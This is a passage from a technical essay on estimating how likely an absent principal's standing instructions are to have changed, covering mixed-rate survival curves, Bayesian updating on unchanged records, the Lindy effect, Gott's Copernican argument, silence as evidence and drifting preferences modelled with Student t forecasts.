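After one year, all six spreads give survival figures within 1.5 percentage points of each other, because survival over a short absence is close to 1 minus the mean rate times the length of the absence. After fifty years, the highest figure is 4,400 times the lowest. For spreads that give a 5% or greater chance of a rate below 0.02, that chance nearly matches the fifty-year survival figure. Survival under the spread with a floor is still slightly higher at fifty years than under the gamma spread with α = 4, but its tail is exponential, so it falls faster after that. After a century, it is 0.04%, compared with 0.08% for the gamma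 spread.

The half-life is much safer to quote than the average time until a change. The six half-lives run from 3.5 to 5 years. The averages are between 5 and 8 years for the known rate, the gamma spread with α = 4 and the spread with a floor, but infinite for the others. Rare, extremely long survivals dominate the sum and make the average infinite, even though the typical instruction doesn't last for ever. Ord warns that such averages depend on durations far beyond any data, and that a new cause of change could cut those durations short. Climate economics has the same problem. Weitzman's *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* describes a model in which even an infinitesimal probability of discount rates near zero makes the expected present cost of warming grow without limit.

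### What a short record can establish

An agent's developers might need to track millions of instructions across many principals to find out which spread is right. Suppose they count how many new instructions last one year, to distinguish the gamma spread with α = 4 from the spread with an immovable fifth. The expected proportions are 82.27% and 82.30%, so they would need about five million instructions for the gap to equal two standard errors, even though 0.7% and 20% of instructions would last fifty years under the two spreads. If they watched for five years, they would need only about 2,500 instructions to distinguish these two spreads, but still about 100,000 to distinguish the immovable fifth from the uniform spread.

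Real records would be harder to interpret than this, because the developers wouldn't know that the mean rate was exactly 0.2. They could adjust the mean of each spread to fit the data, which would bring the early parts of the curves even closer together.

Physicists and chemists have long had this difficulty with decay curves. *Inverse Laplace Transformation Analysis of Stretched Exponential Relaxation* (2021), a study of how magnetisation decays, explains that small errors in a measured curve produce large changes in the inferred spread of rates, and that there is often no unique answer. Zhang (2026), in *How much rate heterogeneity can finite kinetic data hide?*, gives an example using light from a mixture of two fluorescent dyes. Separate measurements put the dyes' lifetimes at 0.48 and 4.03 nanoseconds, yet a single exponential with a lifetime of 3.85 nanoseconds fits all nine readings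 from the mixture. The readings are enough to establish that at least 54% of the early signal came from lifetimes between 1 and 8 nanoseconds, but not that any of it came from lifetimes between 2 and 6 nanoseconds.

A perfectly measured curve would settle the spread of rates only if each preference's rate were constant. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) studies how AI agents' success falls with task length. Zhao proves a result which implies that the curve 5/(5 + t) can come from either a mixture of constant rates or a mixture of rates that all rise with time.

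An immovable share is particularly hard to establish. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues plot data from a leukaemia trial with up to 7.3 years of follow-up. The full curve ends in a plateau of more than a year without a relapse, death or failed treatment. When they cut the same data off after one year, the curve is still falling. They also cite an analysis of six cancer trials at two dates each. In that analysis, cure models fitted to the earlier data could give quite different estimates of average survival from those fitted to the later data, and the earlier estimates could be too high or too low.

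Someone who has not changed yet looks the same as someone who never will. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) cites a result by the statisticians Maller and Zhou that the data can identify the cured share only if observation can continue for as long as the last relapses take to appear. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that researchers who judge this by eye can take a long flat stretch as a sign that they have waited long enough, and so overestimate the cured share.

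Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a rule of thumb for when to trust a cure model. One condition is that, by the end of the study, survival among those who can still change should be less than 5% of overall survival. If a fifth can never change and the rest change at a rate of 0.25 a year, the developers would have to watch their principals for about 18 years to meet this condition. Until then, any fifty-year figure they gave would be largely an assumption.

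### Reasons for a floor or an immovable share

The data are seldom enough to settle the choice, so it has to rest on what is known about the kind of preference. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues similarly recommend that medical researchers ask clinicians whether a cure is plausible before looking at the curve. There was reason to expect a cure for leukaemia, because doctors typically regard patients who survive five years as cured.

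A floor is reasonable when some outside event would overturn even the most settled preference. The hospital might close, or the principal might lose her income and stop giving. If such events happen once in fifty years on average, whatever the principal's character, her rate is at least 0.02 a year. A scandal at the hospital would count only if it would drive away even the most loyal donors. This is a demanding condition, because the floor describes the most settled people, whose preferences provide the fewest observed changes.

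An immovable share is more plausible when a preference depends on a fact that will not change. Someone with a lifelong nut allergy will keep wanting food without nuts. A principal who gives to the hospital where her son died, in his memory, may never consider another charity. An agent that knows why she gives can put more weight on this possibility than one that knows only the amount. Repeated surveys can help show whether a stable group exists for a given kind of preference.

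Both arguments can apply to the same instruction. The memorial gift would still have to change if the hospital closed. Suppose a fifth of the original instructions would otherwise never change. With a background rate of change of 0.02 a year, the unchanged share from this group falls to 7% of all the original instructions after fifty years, and the plateau becomes a slow exponential decline. Knowing of no reason for change is weaker evidence than having a positive reason for stability, and doesn't justify a rate of exactly zero.

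### Reporting a range

An agent can find the lowest and highest confidence allowed by any spread that fits the measurements, rather than choosing a single spread. Zhang uses this method to bound the share of a signal that could come from a given range of rates. If a single reading shows that a fraction m survives to some time, the share with a rate of zero could be anything up to m. For example, if 37% of a group's instructions last five years, almost 37% could be instructions that never change, if nearly all the others changed immediately.

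The same method gives limits on survival. Suppose the records show that exactly 82.3% of instructions last one year and 42.9% last five, and that each instruction has a constant rate of change. Survival at any time after five years is highest if a fifth of the instructions never change and the rest have a rate of 0.25 a year. It is lowest if about 3% change immediately and the rest have a rate of 0.163 a year.

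| Years since last confirmation | Lowest confidence | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 27% |
| 20 | 4% | 21% |
| 50 | 0.03% | 20% |

Errors in the two measurements would widen these ranges, and outside knowledge can narrow them. If the agent has good reason to believe that rates have a floor of 0.02 a year, the highest fifty-year figure drops from 20% to 9%, while the highest ten-year figure drops only from 27% to 26%. The agent should report the floor along with the range, so that anyone who doubts it can use the original fifty-year figure of 20%.

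## How much more to trust a preference seen unchanged for years

The agent watched the principal keep to the same instruction for ten years before she left. The earlier estimate, a 50% chance that she has not changed her mind during her five-year absence, ignores those ten years. People who often change their minds rarely go ten years without doing so, so her record is evidence that she seldom changes her mind. Taking it into account raises the estimate to 75%.

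### Updating on an unbroken record

Seeing no change for T years multiplies the agent's prior density for each rate by exp(−λT). As in the averaging calculation, this turns a gamma prior into another gamma distribution, with the same α and with β + T in place of β. The chance of lasting a further t years is therefore the earlier survival formula with the same replacement:

S(t | T) = ((β + T) ÷ (β + T + t))^α

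Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use this formula for a computer program that has run for T hours without failing. *Survival Times and Probabilities*, a note on how long a web service is likely to last, derives the case α = 1 and observes that the prior has the same effect as some extra time of observed survival. In the principal's case β is 5, so the agent starts as though it had seen five unchanged years, and after ten real ones it reasons as though it had seen fifteen.

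The table shows the chance that an instruction lasts another five years. All three columns start from a mean rate of 0.2 a year.

| Observed record | α = 1, β = 5 | α = 4, β = 20 | Rate known to be 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 41% | 37% |
| 5 years | 67% | 48% | 37% |
| 10 years | 75% | 54% | 37% |
| 20 years | 83% | 62% | 37% |
| 40 years | 90% | 73% | 37% |

An agent that already has a survival curve S for new instructions can also find the chance that a preference unchanged for T years will last t more, by dividing S(T + t) by S(T). This works for any spread of rates, but the result depends on the spread. For a preference unchanged for ten years, the chance of lasting another five is 60% if the spread has a floor of 0.05, 68% if it is uniform, and 82% if a fifth of preferences never change.

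The prior has to describe new instructions. Suppose the figure of 0.2 came from a survey of donors who had already supported the same charity for ten years. The most changeable donors would have stopped supporting it before the survey began. If the agent then updated on the principal's own ten years without a change, it would count the same evidence twice.

### The rate to expect after T years

After an unbroken record, the mean of the updated gamma distribution is α/(β + T). This is easier to interpret in terms of the prior mean, m, and the relative spread, CV, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a gamma distribution, m = α/β and CV² = 1/α, so 1/β = CV² × m. Dividing the top and bottom of α/(β + T) by β gives

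expected rate = m ÷ (1 + T/β) = m ÷ (1 + CV² × m × T)

m × T is the number of changes the agent would have expected during the record, which for the principal is 0.2 × 10, or 2. If α = 1, CV² is 1, and the expected rate falls from 0.2 to 0.2/3, or 0.067 a year. If α = 4, CV² is 1/4, and the rate falls only to 0.133. If the rate is known, CV is zero and the record doesn't change the expected rate. Ten unchanged years therefore lower the expected rate more when similar people differ more in how fast their preferences change.

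The expected rate halves after 1/(CV² × m) years, which is five years if α = 1 and twenty if α = 4. If principals differed only as much as the Boeing air conditioners did, with a CV² of about 0.11, it would take 45 years.

The formula is exact only for gamma spreads, but it is a good approximation for any spread when the record is short, because it gives the correct initial slope. Whatever the spread, the effective rate initially falls at a rate equal to the variance of λ, which is CV² × m².

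A long unbroken record lowers the agent's estimate of the rate but doesn't make the estimate more precise relative to its size. The CV stays the same because α does. With α = 1, the mean and standard deviation both start at 0.2 and fall to 0.067 after ten years without a change.

Littlewood and Strigini asked whether testing could show that critical software was safe enough. Civil aircraft, for example, must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. If we start with a prior meant to express complete ignorance, a program must run for a billion hours without failing before it has an even chance of running for another billion without failing. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers who need a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially have to believe the software is that reliable before they start testing.

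The agent has a milder form of this problem. To be 95% sure that an instruction had lasted through a five-year absence, it would need an unbroken record of 90 years with α = 1 and about 370 years with α = 4. Confidence that high has to come from something else, such as a reason why this preference is unlikely to change, or a fresh confirmation.

Methods that use no prior don't justify any more trust. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, a chapter on software testing, gives the failure-free running time an engineer needs to claim a low failure rate with 95% confidence. To claim a rate below one in 100,000 hours, the engineer needs 300,000 hours without a failure. The required time is three divided by the rate, because when three failures are expected, the chance of seeing none is only 5%. By this standard, the principal's ten years without a change show only that her rate of change is below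 0.3 a year, and that limit is higher than the agent's original estimate of 0.2.

### Records that include changes

Suppose instead that the principal changed her mind n times during the T years. Each change contributes a factor of λ to the probability of the record, and the unchanged stretches between them contribute exp(−λT) altogether. The updated distribution is then gamma with α + n in place of α and β + T in place of β, and the expected rate is

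(α + n) ÷ (β + T)

This is an average of the prior mean, α/β, weighted by β, and the principal's own frequency of change, n/T, weighted by T. With β = 5, the agent should give her ten-year record twice as much weight as what it knows about other people.

| Changes in ten years | Expected rate per year | Relative spread of the rate | Chance of lasting five more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 1.00 | 75% |
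| 1 | 0.133 | 0.71 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.58 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.267 | 0.50 | 32% |

The agent expected two changes, so seeing two leaves the mean rate at 0.2. But the preference's chance of lasting five more years is 42%, compared with 50% for a principal the agent knows nothing about. The chance is lower because the two changes make very low rates less likely, and very low rates keep the average survival curve high.

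Jewell notes that when the rate is constant, only the number of events matters, not their dates. For example, two principals might each change charity once in ten years, one in the first year and the other in the last. The first has supported her present charity for about nine years and the second for a few months. The formula gives both preferences a 56% chance of lasting five more years, whereas trusting each according to its age would favor the older one.

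The calculation assumes that a person's rate of change stays the same with each new choice of charity. But someone who tries three charities in two years and then finds one she loves may have a lower rate from then on. In that case, the nine-year-old choice would deserve more trust than the new one, the dates would matter, and the constant-rate model would need replacing.

### The Lindy effect

How long does an instruction have left? Setting S(t | T) to one half and solving for t gives the median remaining life:

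median remaining life = (2^(1/α) − 1) × (β + T)

If α = 1, this is β + T, so each unchanged year adds one year to the median remaining life. The principal's instruction had a median remaining life of five years when it was new and fifteen when she left. If α = 4, each unchanged year adds only about ten weeks. Schmittlein and Morrison (1981), in *The Median Residual Lifetime*, prove that a gamma mixture of constant rates is the only distribution whose median remaining life rises in a straight line with age.

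When α = 1 and the record is much longer than β, the median remaining life is close to the length of the record itself. This is the best-known form of the Lindy effect, the rule that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. For the principal's ten-year record, the rule gives a 10/15, or 67%, chance of five more years, compared with 75% from the full formula. For a forty-year record, the two figures are 89% and 90%. The rule fails for a brand-new instruction, because it gives the instruction no chance of lasting any time at all.

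A version of the rule goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. As Ord explains, Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white, and putting each one back. If every mixture is equally likely beforehand and the first n balls are white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). If each year is a draw and each change of mind is a black ball, then after ten unchanged years the chance of one more is 11/12, and the chance of five more is 11/16, or 69%. *Survival Times and Probabilities* points out a flaw in this method: the answer depends on the unit of time. Counting in months lowers the 69% to 67%. Assuming that changes of mind occur at a constant rate in continuous time avoids this.

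The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians used to meet. In a 1964 article, the writer Albert Goldman described their belief that a comedian has a limited stock of material, so one who appears on television every week will soon be finished. That is almost the opposite of the modern rule, and Ord doubts that Goldman was describing the same principle. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot gave the name its present meaning in 1982, writing that a person's body of work, however long, will on average continue for as long again. In *Antifragile* (2012), Nassim Taleb extended the idea to anything that does not naturally perish. For example, a book that has been in print for forty years can expect another forty. *Lindy's Law* (Eliazar, 2017) describes things that follow the rule as anti-aging and connects the rule to the Pareto distribution.

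Mandelbrot and Taleb wrote about the average remaining life, while the version above uses the median. Ord shows that the two rules conflict, so anyone who uses the Lindy effect to get a number has to say which rule they mean. The average remaining life is (β + T)/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1. For a very old preference, the average equals the age only if α = 2, while the median equals the age only if α = 1, which makes the average infinite. For an instruction that has stood for ten years, the median rule gives a 50% chance of another ten years, and the average rule gives 25%.

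Taleb also makes a weaker claim, that remaining life rises with age. This holds for every gamma spread in this section, as long as the agent is unsure of the rate. Taleb treats survival as a sign of robustness and restricts the effect to things that don't perish. Ord disputes the restriction because many insects, frogs and grasses are perishable but still have falling death rates over much of their lives.

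### Gott's Copernican argument

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula without mentioning rates. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed that nothing was special about the timing of the visit. On that assumption, there was a 50% chance that the visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence, which would mean the Wall had between 2⅔ and 24 years left. It came down twenty years after the visit. Gott called the assumption Copernican, after Copernicus, who denied that the Earth has a special place, and published the argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

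Suppose an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a thing's life, and finds it T years old. The chance that it is in the first third of its life is 1/3. If it is, it will last at least another 2T years, so the chance of its lasting that long is also 1/3. By the same reasoning, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is T/(T + t), which is the gamma formula with α = 1 and β = 0.

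For 95% confidence, Gott's range for the remaining life runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. Gott tested this on 44 plays that were running in New York on the day the article appeared. By 2016, according to Ord, 42 had closed, all of them within the range. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports a similar test on 313 world leaders. Of the 312 cases then settled, the range was right in 295, or 94.55%. (This assumes that no leader stays in office past the age of 100.)

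Such a wide range is easy to satisfy. For a ten-year-old instruction, it runs from three months to 390 years.

The physicist Carlton Caves objected to the whole approach in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). He imagines meeting a woman on her 50th birthday. Gott's formula gives her a 50% chance of living past 100 and a 33% chance of living past 150. He also considers an atom that decays at a constant rate, with an average life of twenty minutes. If someone excited the atom fifteen minutes ago, the formula gives it a 20% chance of lasting another hour. The right answer is 5%, regardless of how long ago the atom was excited.

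Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains the error. An observer who knows only that something is in progress can reasonably assume a 50% chance that it is in the first half of its life. But without knowing its age, the observer can't turn this into a forecast in years. Once the observer learns the age, they should compare it with other things that have reached the same age. How much longer those last depends on the prior, which the Copernican assumption does not determine.

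Gott had defended the formula with his own prior, a probability density proportional to 1 divided by the total duration. He then divided by the duration again, because the longer something lasts, the more other ages it could have been observed at. Caves replies that a longer-lasting thing is also more likely to be in progress when an observer arrives, which cancels the second division. Gott's forecasts therefore require a prior density proportional to 1 divided by the square of the duration, which Caves accepts only for something with no identifiable time scale.

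Preferences about giving do have time scales. In the gamma formula, the time scale is β, which is five years for the principal. Gott's formula uses zero instead, but an agent that knows roughly how often people change charities has no reason to set β to zero.

In 1999 Caves also collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department, and six were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its current age. Gott declined. By 2008 all six had died, so Caves would have won every bet.

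Gott replies that the formula applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, but not to the oldest ones, which are special by definition. He expected the 95% range to be right for at least 22 of the 24. He also excludes weddings, because the guests are there specifically to see the beginning of a marriage. These exceptions cover most of the cases that matter to the agent. Like a wedding guest, it is usually present at the beginning, because it first hears an instruction when the principal gives it. If it later singles out an instruction for being unusually old, that instruction is not a random pick, just as the oldest dog is not. The gamma formula doesn't need these exceptions, because it gives a separate answer for each length of record.

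Gott agrees that better data can narrow a forecast. When the article appeared, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, which gave a 95% range of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. Gott narrows this to 72 to 4,295 days by using the terms of earlier presidents, and to 226 to 2,796 days by adding the constitutional rules. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the article appeared.

### Calibrated but often inaccurate

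The Lindy rule is well calibrated in one way even where it makes no sense as a forecast. Ord imagines estimating each person's remaining life once a year as equal to their present age. For a man who dies at 80, every estimate before 40 is too low and every estimate after 40 is too high. Every other lifespan also divides at its midpoint, so half of all the estimates are too low and half are too high whatever the pattern of deaths, though many are very wrong.

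The same thing happens with preferences. Suppose an agent receives a steady stream of instructions, all of which change at a known rate of 0.2 a year. It guesses that each instruction now on file will last as long again as it has lasted so far. Half of these guesses will be too low and half too high, and the average error will be five years. If the agent guessed 3.5 years for every instruction, half would still be too low and half too high, but the average error would be only 3.5 years. The rule is especially misleading for the oldest instructions. Under the rule, a ten-year-old instruction has a 50% chance of lasting another ten years, but the true chance is 13.5%.

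Ord shows that the Lindy rule is as accurate as the true median at every age only if the survival curve is a power law with α = 1. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence for trusting an old preference. The agent would need to check how accurate its forecasts were for old preferences alone.

### Counting an absence as a record

In all these formulas, T must count only time during which the agent would have seen a change. The most serious mistake is to include the absence. An agent that did this would credit the principal's instruction with a fifteen-year record, treat it as certainly unchanged today, and put its chance of lasting another five years at 20/25, or 80%. The correct figures are 75% for today and 15/25, or 60%, for five years from now. The error grows with the length of the absence. After twenty years away, the chance that she has never changed her mind is 43%, but the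 mistaken agent would count a thirty-year record and be even more confident.

This can happen in software without anyone deciding that it should. When estimating how long stored facts last, Karhade counts a fact with no newer entry as having survived until the present day. Karhade finds that older facts are less likely to be replaced in all the groups of Wikipedia facts that had any replacements, and in nine out of ten groups of facts about simulated patients. The exception is chemotherapy drugs, which patients take in courses that end.

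The assumption does little harm for Wikipedia, because a sentence that nobody has edited is still there. But a patient's job or weight may have no new entry only because nobody has asked. Facts that nobody checks would then seem to last a long time, and the rate of change would seem to fall as facts get older, even if the true rate were constant. Some of the effect in the patient data could come from this, and some from mixing facts that change at different rates.

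Epidemiologists face the same problem when death records are incomplete. *Impact of unlinked deaths and coding changes on mortality trends*, a study of Swiss data, explains that missing deaths make the death rate look too low because researchers count too few deaths and keep adding years of life for people who have already died.

A file that contains only survivors is just as misleading. *Comment on 'Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws'* criticises a study that found these animals' death rate does not rise with age. The study's data showed no deaths for nearly thirty years, because the researchers had included only animals that were alive after January 2008. The original team replied that a further analysis had dealt with this and left their conclusion unchanged, but the critics doubted that any such analysis could make up for the missing records. An agent has the same problem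 if it deletes each instruction when the principal replaces it, because its file then contains only instructions that have never been replaced.

### When silence is evidence

Silence during an absence does count for something if the principal would have reported a change. Let S be the chance that she has not changed her mind, before taking the silence into account, and let q be the chance that the agent would have heard if she had. If she hasn't changed her mind, there is nothing to report. If she has, the agent hears nothing with probability 1 − q. Bayes' rule gives

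P(unchanged, given silence) = S ÷ (S + (1 − q)(1 − S))

| Chance that the agent would have heard of a change, q | Chance that the preference is unchanged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.8 | 94% |
| 0.97 | 99% |

If q = 0, the 75% stays at 75%, however long the silence lasts. Silence multiplies the odds of a change by 1 − q. At q = 0.8, the odds fall from 1:3 to 1:15.

To estimate q, the agent has to consider each step a report requires. She would have to notice that her wishes had changed, remember that the agent was still acting on the old ones, and care enough to write, and her letter would have to arrive. If each of these four steps has a 90% chance, q is only about 66%. It is lower for a change in the last few weeks, since the letter may still be on its way.

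The formula treats the whole absence as one chance to report. If the principal might change her mind several times, and would report each change with probability q, t years of absence without a report add q × t years to the record. With q = 0.8, five such years count as four observed years. The probability that she has never changed her mind is then (15 + 4)/20, or 95%. This is slightly higher than the 94% in the table because several changes would give the agent several chances to hear of one.

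Silence can also be evidence that a preference has changed. Suppose the principal had promised to write at least once to confirm her instruction if she still agreed with it. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that she would have written if her preference hadn't changed, and a 20% chance if it had. No letter arrives. The probability of silence was 40% if she had kept her preference and 80% if she hadn't, so the agent's probability that she still holds it falls from 75% to 60%.

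The observed record needs the same scrutiny. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* describes a blind person who draws balls from an urn and reports their colours at random. An urn of white balls would produce as many reports of black as of white, so the reports would give no information about its contents. In practice, people overlook failures, but the mathematics for a record without failures assumes that they never do. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* lists two assumptions behind claims based on such a record for software: the test reports a failure if and only if there is one, and the test conditions match those in which people will use the program.

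The agent could be wrong about either. The principal may have repeated her instruction out of habit or to avoid a discussion, and the agent may have mistaken this for agreement. Her preference also held steady for ten years while she was at home, perhaps within sight of the hospital. Moving far away may have changed how likely she is to reconsider, so the record may be weaker evidence about the absence than the formula implies.

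### The same answer at two dates

Even if the principal confirms the instruction after five years of silence, she may have switched to the school and back in the meantime. Karhade's method ignores this possibility because it assumes that a preference stayed the same between two matching observations.

How much it matters depends on the number of alternatives. Suppose the principal changes her mind at a known rate of 0.2 a year and chooses at random among the other options each time. If the hospital and the school are the only two options, the chance that she gives the same answer five years later is

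(1 + exp(−2 × 0.2 × 5)) ÷ 2 = 57%

The chance that she never changed her preference is 37%. So only about 65% of principals who give the same answer twice kept to it throughout. With ten equally attractive charities, a return to the first is much less likely, so that share rises to 93%.

Matching answers are therefore weak evidence of a low rate when there are only two options. Someone who switched between the hospital and the school every month or so would still give the same answer half the time. A perfectly settled principal always would, so one matching pair of answers can at most double the odds that she is settled rather than restless. An agent that entered two matching answers ten years apart as T = 10 would greatly overstate its evidence, because it would be treating them like ten years of frequent conversation, which would have exposed a restless principal many times over.

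## Preferences that drift at an unknown speed

The principal can also change her mind gradually. Suppose that when she left, she wanted to give the hospital 10% of her income. If her attachment to it weakens slightly in some months and strengthens in others, the share she would choose today might be 9.4% or 11.2%. The share has almost certainly changed, so the agent needs to estimate by how much.

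### Drift at a known speed

The simplest model of drift is a random walk. The absence is divided into short slices, and in each slice the preferred share moves up or down by a small random amount that doesn't depend on earlier moves. The variances of independent moves add up, so if one year contributes a variance of σ², t years contribute σ²t. A sum of many small independent moves is close to normal, so the forecast is a normal distribution centred on the last confirmed share, with variance σ²t. The *volatility*, σ, is the speed of drift.

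If σ is one percentage point, the standard deviation of the forecast is 1 point after one year, 2.2 points after five and 7.1 after fifty. It grows with the square root of time because upward and downward moves partly cancel out. After the principal's five-year absence, there is a 63% chance that her preferred share is still within two points of 10%. Two points is a fifth of 10%, the threshold suggested earlier for counting the instruction as changed.

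As with a known rate of switching, a known volatility makes the length of the record irrelevant. Only the last confirmed share and the time since then affect the forecast. (The model is an approximation, because nobody can prefer to give less than nothing. It works best for moves much smaller than ten points.)

### Averaging over the speed

An agent that doesn't know σ can average the forecasts for different speeds, just as it averaged survival curves for different rates. The algebra is easiest with the *precision*, w = 1/σ². If w has a gamma distribution with shape a and rate parameter b, then σ² has an inverse-gamma distribution, with mean b/(a − 1) when a is greater than 1.

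For a given w, the density of a shift x after time t is

√(w ÷ (2πt)) × exp(−wx² ÷ (2t))

Multiply this by the gamma density, which contributes w^(a−1) exp(−bw) and a constant. The terms that involve w combine into

w^(a − 1/2) × exp(−(b + x²/(2t))w)

This has the form of another gamma density, with a + 1/2 in place of a and b + x²/(2t) in place of b. Its integral over w is a constant times (b + x²/(2t))^−(a + 1/2), so the density of the forecast is proportional to

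(1 + x² ÷ (2bt))^−(a + 1/2)

This is Student's t distribution, best known from tests on small samples. Its standard form, with ν degrees of freedom and scale s, is (1 + x²/(νs²))^−(ν + 1)/2. Matching the two gives ν = 2a and s = √(bt/a).

Suppose the principal has been away for one year, and that a = 2 and b = 1, so the average σ² is 1. The forecast then has 4 degrees of freedom, a scale of 0.71 and a variance of 1. The table compares it with a normal forecast of the same variance.

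| Shift in either direction greater than | Speed unknown | Speed known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 52% | 62% |
| 1 point | 23% | 32% |
| 2 points | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| 3 points | 1.3% | 0.27% |
| 4 points | 0.48% | 0.006% |

Uncertainty about the speed makes a shift of more than four points 76 times as likely, but it makes a shift of more than one point less likely. This is because the average includes slow drifters, who have barely moved, and fast drifters, who may have moved a long way. The heavy tail here comes from unusually changeable preferences, whereas in the survival curves for switches it came from unusually durable ones.

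Economists have used the same mixture for share prices. *The Distribution of Share Price Changes* (Praetz, 1972) and *A Comparison of the Stable and Student Distributions* (Blattberg and Gonedes, 1974) argue that a Student t describes price changes better than the stable distributions Benoît Mandelbrot had proposed, which are also heavy-tailed.

Time widens the forecast without changing its shape, because t appears in the scale but not in the degrees of freedom. After four years, every distance in the table doubles, so there is a 0.48% chance of a shift of more than eight points. The shape stays the same because the model assumes a single unknown volatility for all the principal's moves. If her volatility took a fresh value every month, the forecast would get closer to a normal distribution as the moves added up. *Non Gaussian Price Dynamics* (2012) models market volatility as hardly changing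 over days or weeks but changing a lot over months or years, so returns keep their non-normal shape when added over longer periods. If the principal's speed of drift varies over her life, the Student t will overstate the tails for very long absences.

The far tail depends heavily on how much volatility the agent considers possible. Weitzman (2005), in *A Unified Bayesian Theory of Equity "Puzzles"*, uses the Student t distribution to explain why American shares have earned about six percentage points a year more than safe bills. A standard model with a known variance of economic growth predicts a gap of about 0.08 points. When Weitzman treats the variance as unknown, the predicted gap becomes infinite, because the tail of the Student t makes disasters too likely. He has to cap the variance to get a finite answer, which remains sensitive to the cap however much data investors have. Weitzman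 (2007), in *Subjective Expectations and Asset-Return Puzzles*, describes the extra weight in the tails as permanent. Bakshi and Skoulakis (2010), in *Do subjective expectations explain asset pricing puzzles?*, reply that the model gives finite answers with more realistic priors for volatility. The principal's share must lie between 0% and 100%, so infinite losses don't arise, but an agent that is especially averse to large errors still has to consider the upper limit of its prior on volatility.

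### Learning the speed from repeated readings

Suppose the agent learns the principal's exact preferred share several times during the observed record. Call the movement between two successive readings y and the time between them d. For a given precision, the density of that movement is proportional to w^(1/2) exp(−wy²/(2d)). Multiplying the prior by one such factor for each of n movements gives another gamma distribution, with

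new a = a + n/2

new b = b + ½ × (the sum of y²/d over all the movements)

Weitzman uses almost the same rules for economic growth, but measures each year's growth from the sample average because the average is also unknown.

The table shows the effect of ten yearly movements, starting from a = 2 and b = 1. The last column gives the chance that, after a five-year absence, the principal's preferred share is more than two points from the last reading.

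| Size of each yearly movement | Expected σ² | Degrees of freedom | Chance of being more than two points away |
|---|---|---|---|
| No readings | 1 | 4 | 27% |
| 0.2 points | 0.2 | 14 | 5% |
| 1 point | 1 | 14 | 35% |
| 2 points | 3.5 | 14 | 61% |

Ten nearly identical readings lower the expected σ² to a fifth of its original value, because a rises while b stays almost the same. They also thin the tails, so the chance of a shift beyond four standard deviations falls from 0.48% to 0.07%, still 11 times the figure for a normal distribution. Erratic readings thin the tails too, because the thinning depends on the number of readings. During an absence, a and b don't change because there are no readings.

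A record of drift lets an agent estimate how fast its preferences change more precisely than a record without switches does. Ten years without a switch lower the expected rate of switching but leave the agent's relative uncertainty about that rate unchanged. When preferences drift, each movement in the preferred share, even a tiny one, is a measurement of the speed, so the agent's relative uncertainty shrinks as measurements accumulate.

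A single matching answer after a long gap is much weaker evidence of slow drift. If the principal returns after five years and again says exactly 10%, a rises only to 2.5 and the expected σ² falls only to 0.67. Her preference may have drifted away and back in the meantime.

The formula suspiciously raises *a* by as much for ten readings in ten weeks as for ten readings in ten years. This is correct for a perfect random walk with exact readings, because its short movements are as informative about speed as its long ones. But people round their answers. A principal who says "a tenth" every week could be drifting between 9.5% and 10.5% without the agent noticing. Measurement error also affects frequent readings most.

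### Noise that looks like drift

The principal's answer may differ from her settled wish because of her mood, the wording of the question or a careless estimate. *A model for learning* (Piray and Daw, 2021) combines a random walk with random errors in each reading. It calls the variance of the errors stochasticity, which this section calls noise, s.

The difference between two readings contains two errors, one from each reading. Over a gap of length t, its variance is therefore

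σ²t + 2s

If the principal's preference never moves but each answer has an error with a variance of 0.5, her yearly answers will differ by as much as if her preference were drifting with σ² = 1 a year. An agent that ignored this noise would put a standard deviation of 2.2 points on her preference after five years. Asking more often would make the mistake worse, because with monthly answers the same errors would look like a σ² of 12 a year.

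Drift can be told apart from noise because it accumulates. The differences it causes grow with the time between readings, while those caused by noise are the same size over a month or a decade. Noise also tends to make successive changes reverse direction, since an answer that is too high is usually followed by a lower one. Piray and Daw describe the same contrast in terms of the correlation between neighbouring readings, which drift raises and noise lowers.

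An agent that knows both variances can combine old and new answers with a standard method called the Kalman filter. It moves its estimate part of the way towards each new reading, by the fraction

(u + v) ÷ (u + v + s)

where u is the variance of its previous estimate and v is the variance that drift has added since. With yearly readings and s = 0.5, this fraction settles at 73% if σ² is 1 and at 25% if σ² is 0.04. For the slow drifter, the agent should rely mainly on the long-run pattern of answers. After five years without a reading, the fractions for the first new answer are 91% and 39%, because more drift has had time to build up.

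The pattern of surprises matters as well as their size. Piray and Daw discuss an experiment in which rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock. Rats that then had a few trials with no shock adapted faster when the shock later became stronger. But animals rewarded only half the time take longer to stop responding when the rewards end. Piray and Daw's model reproduces both results because it treats a break in a steady pattern as a sign of change and constant irregularity as noise. Likewise, if the principal answers 10% for ten years and then 13% twice, her preference has probably changed. If her answers have always ranged from 7% to 13%, two answers of 13% are little evidence of change.

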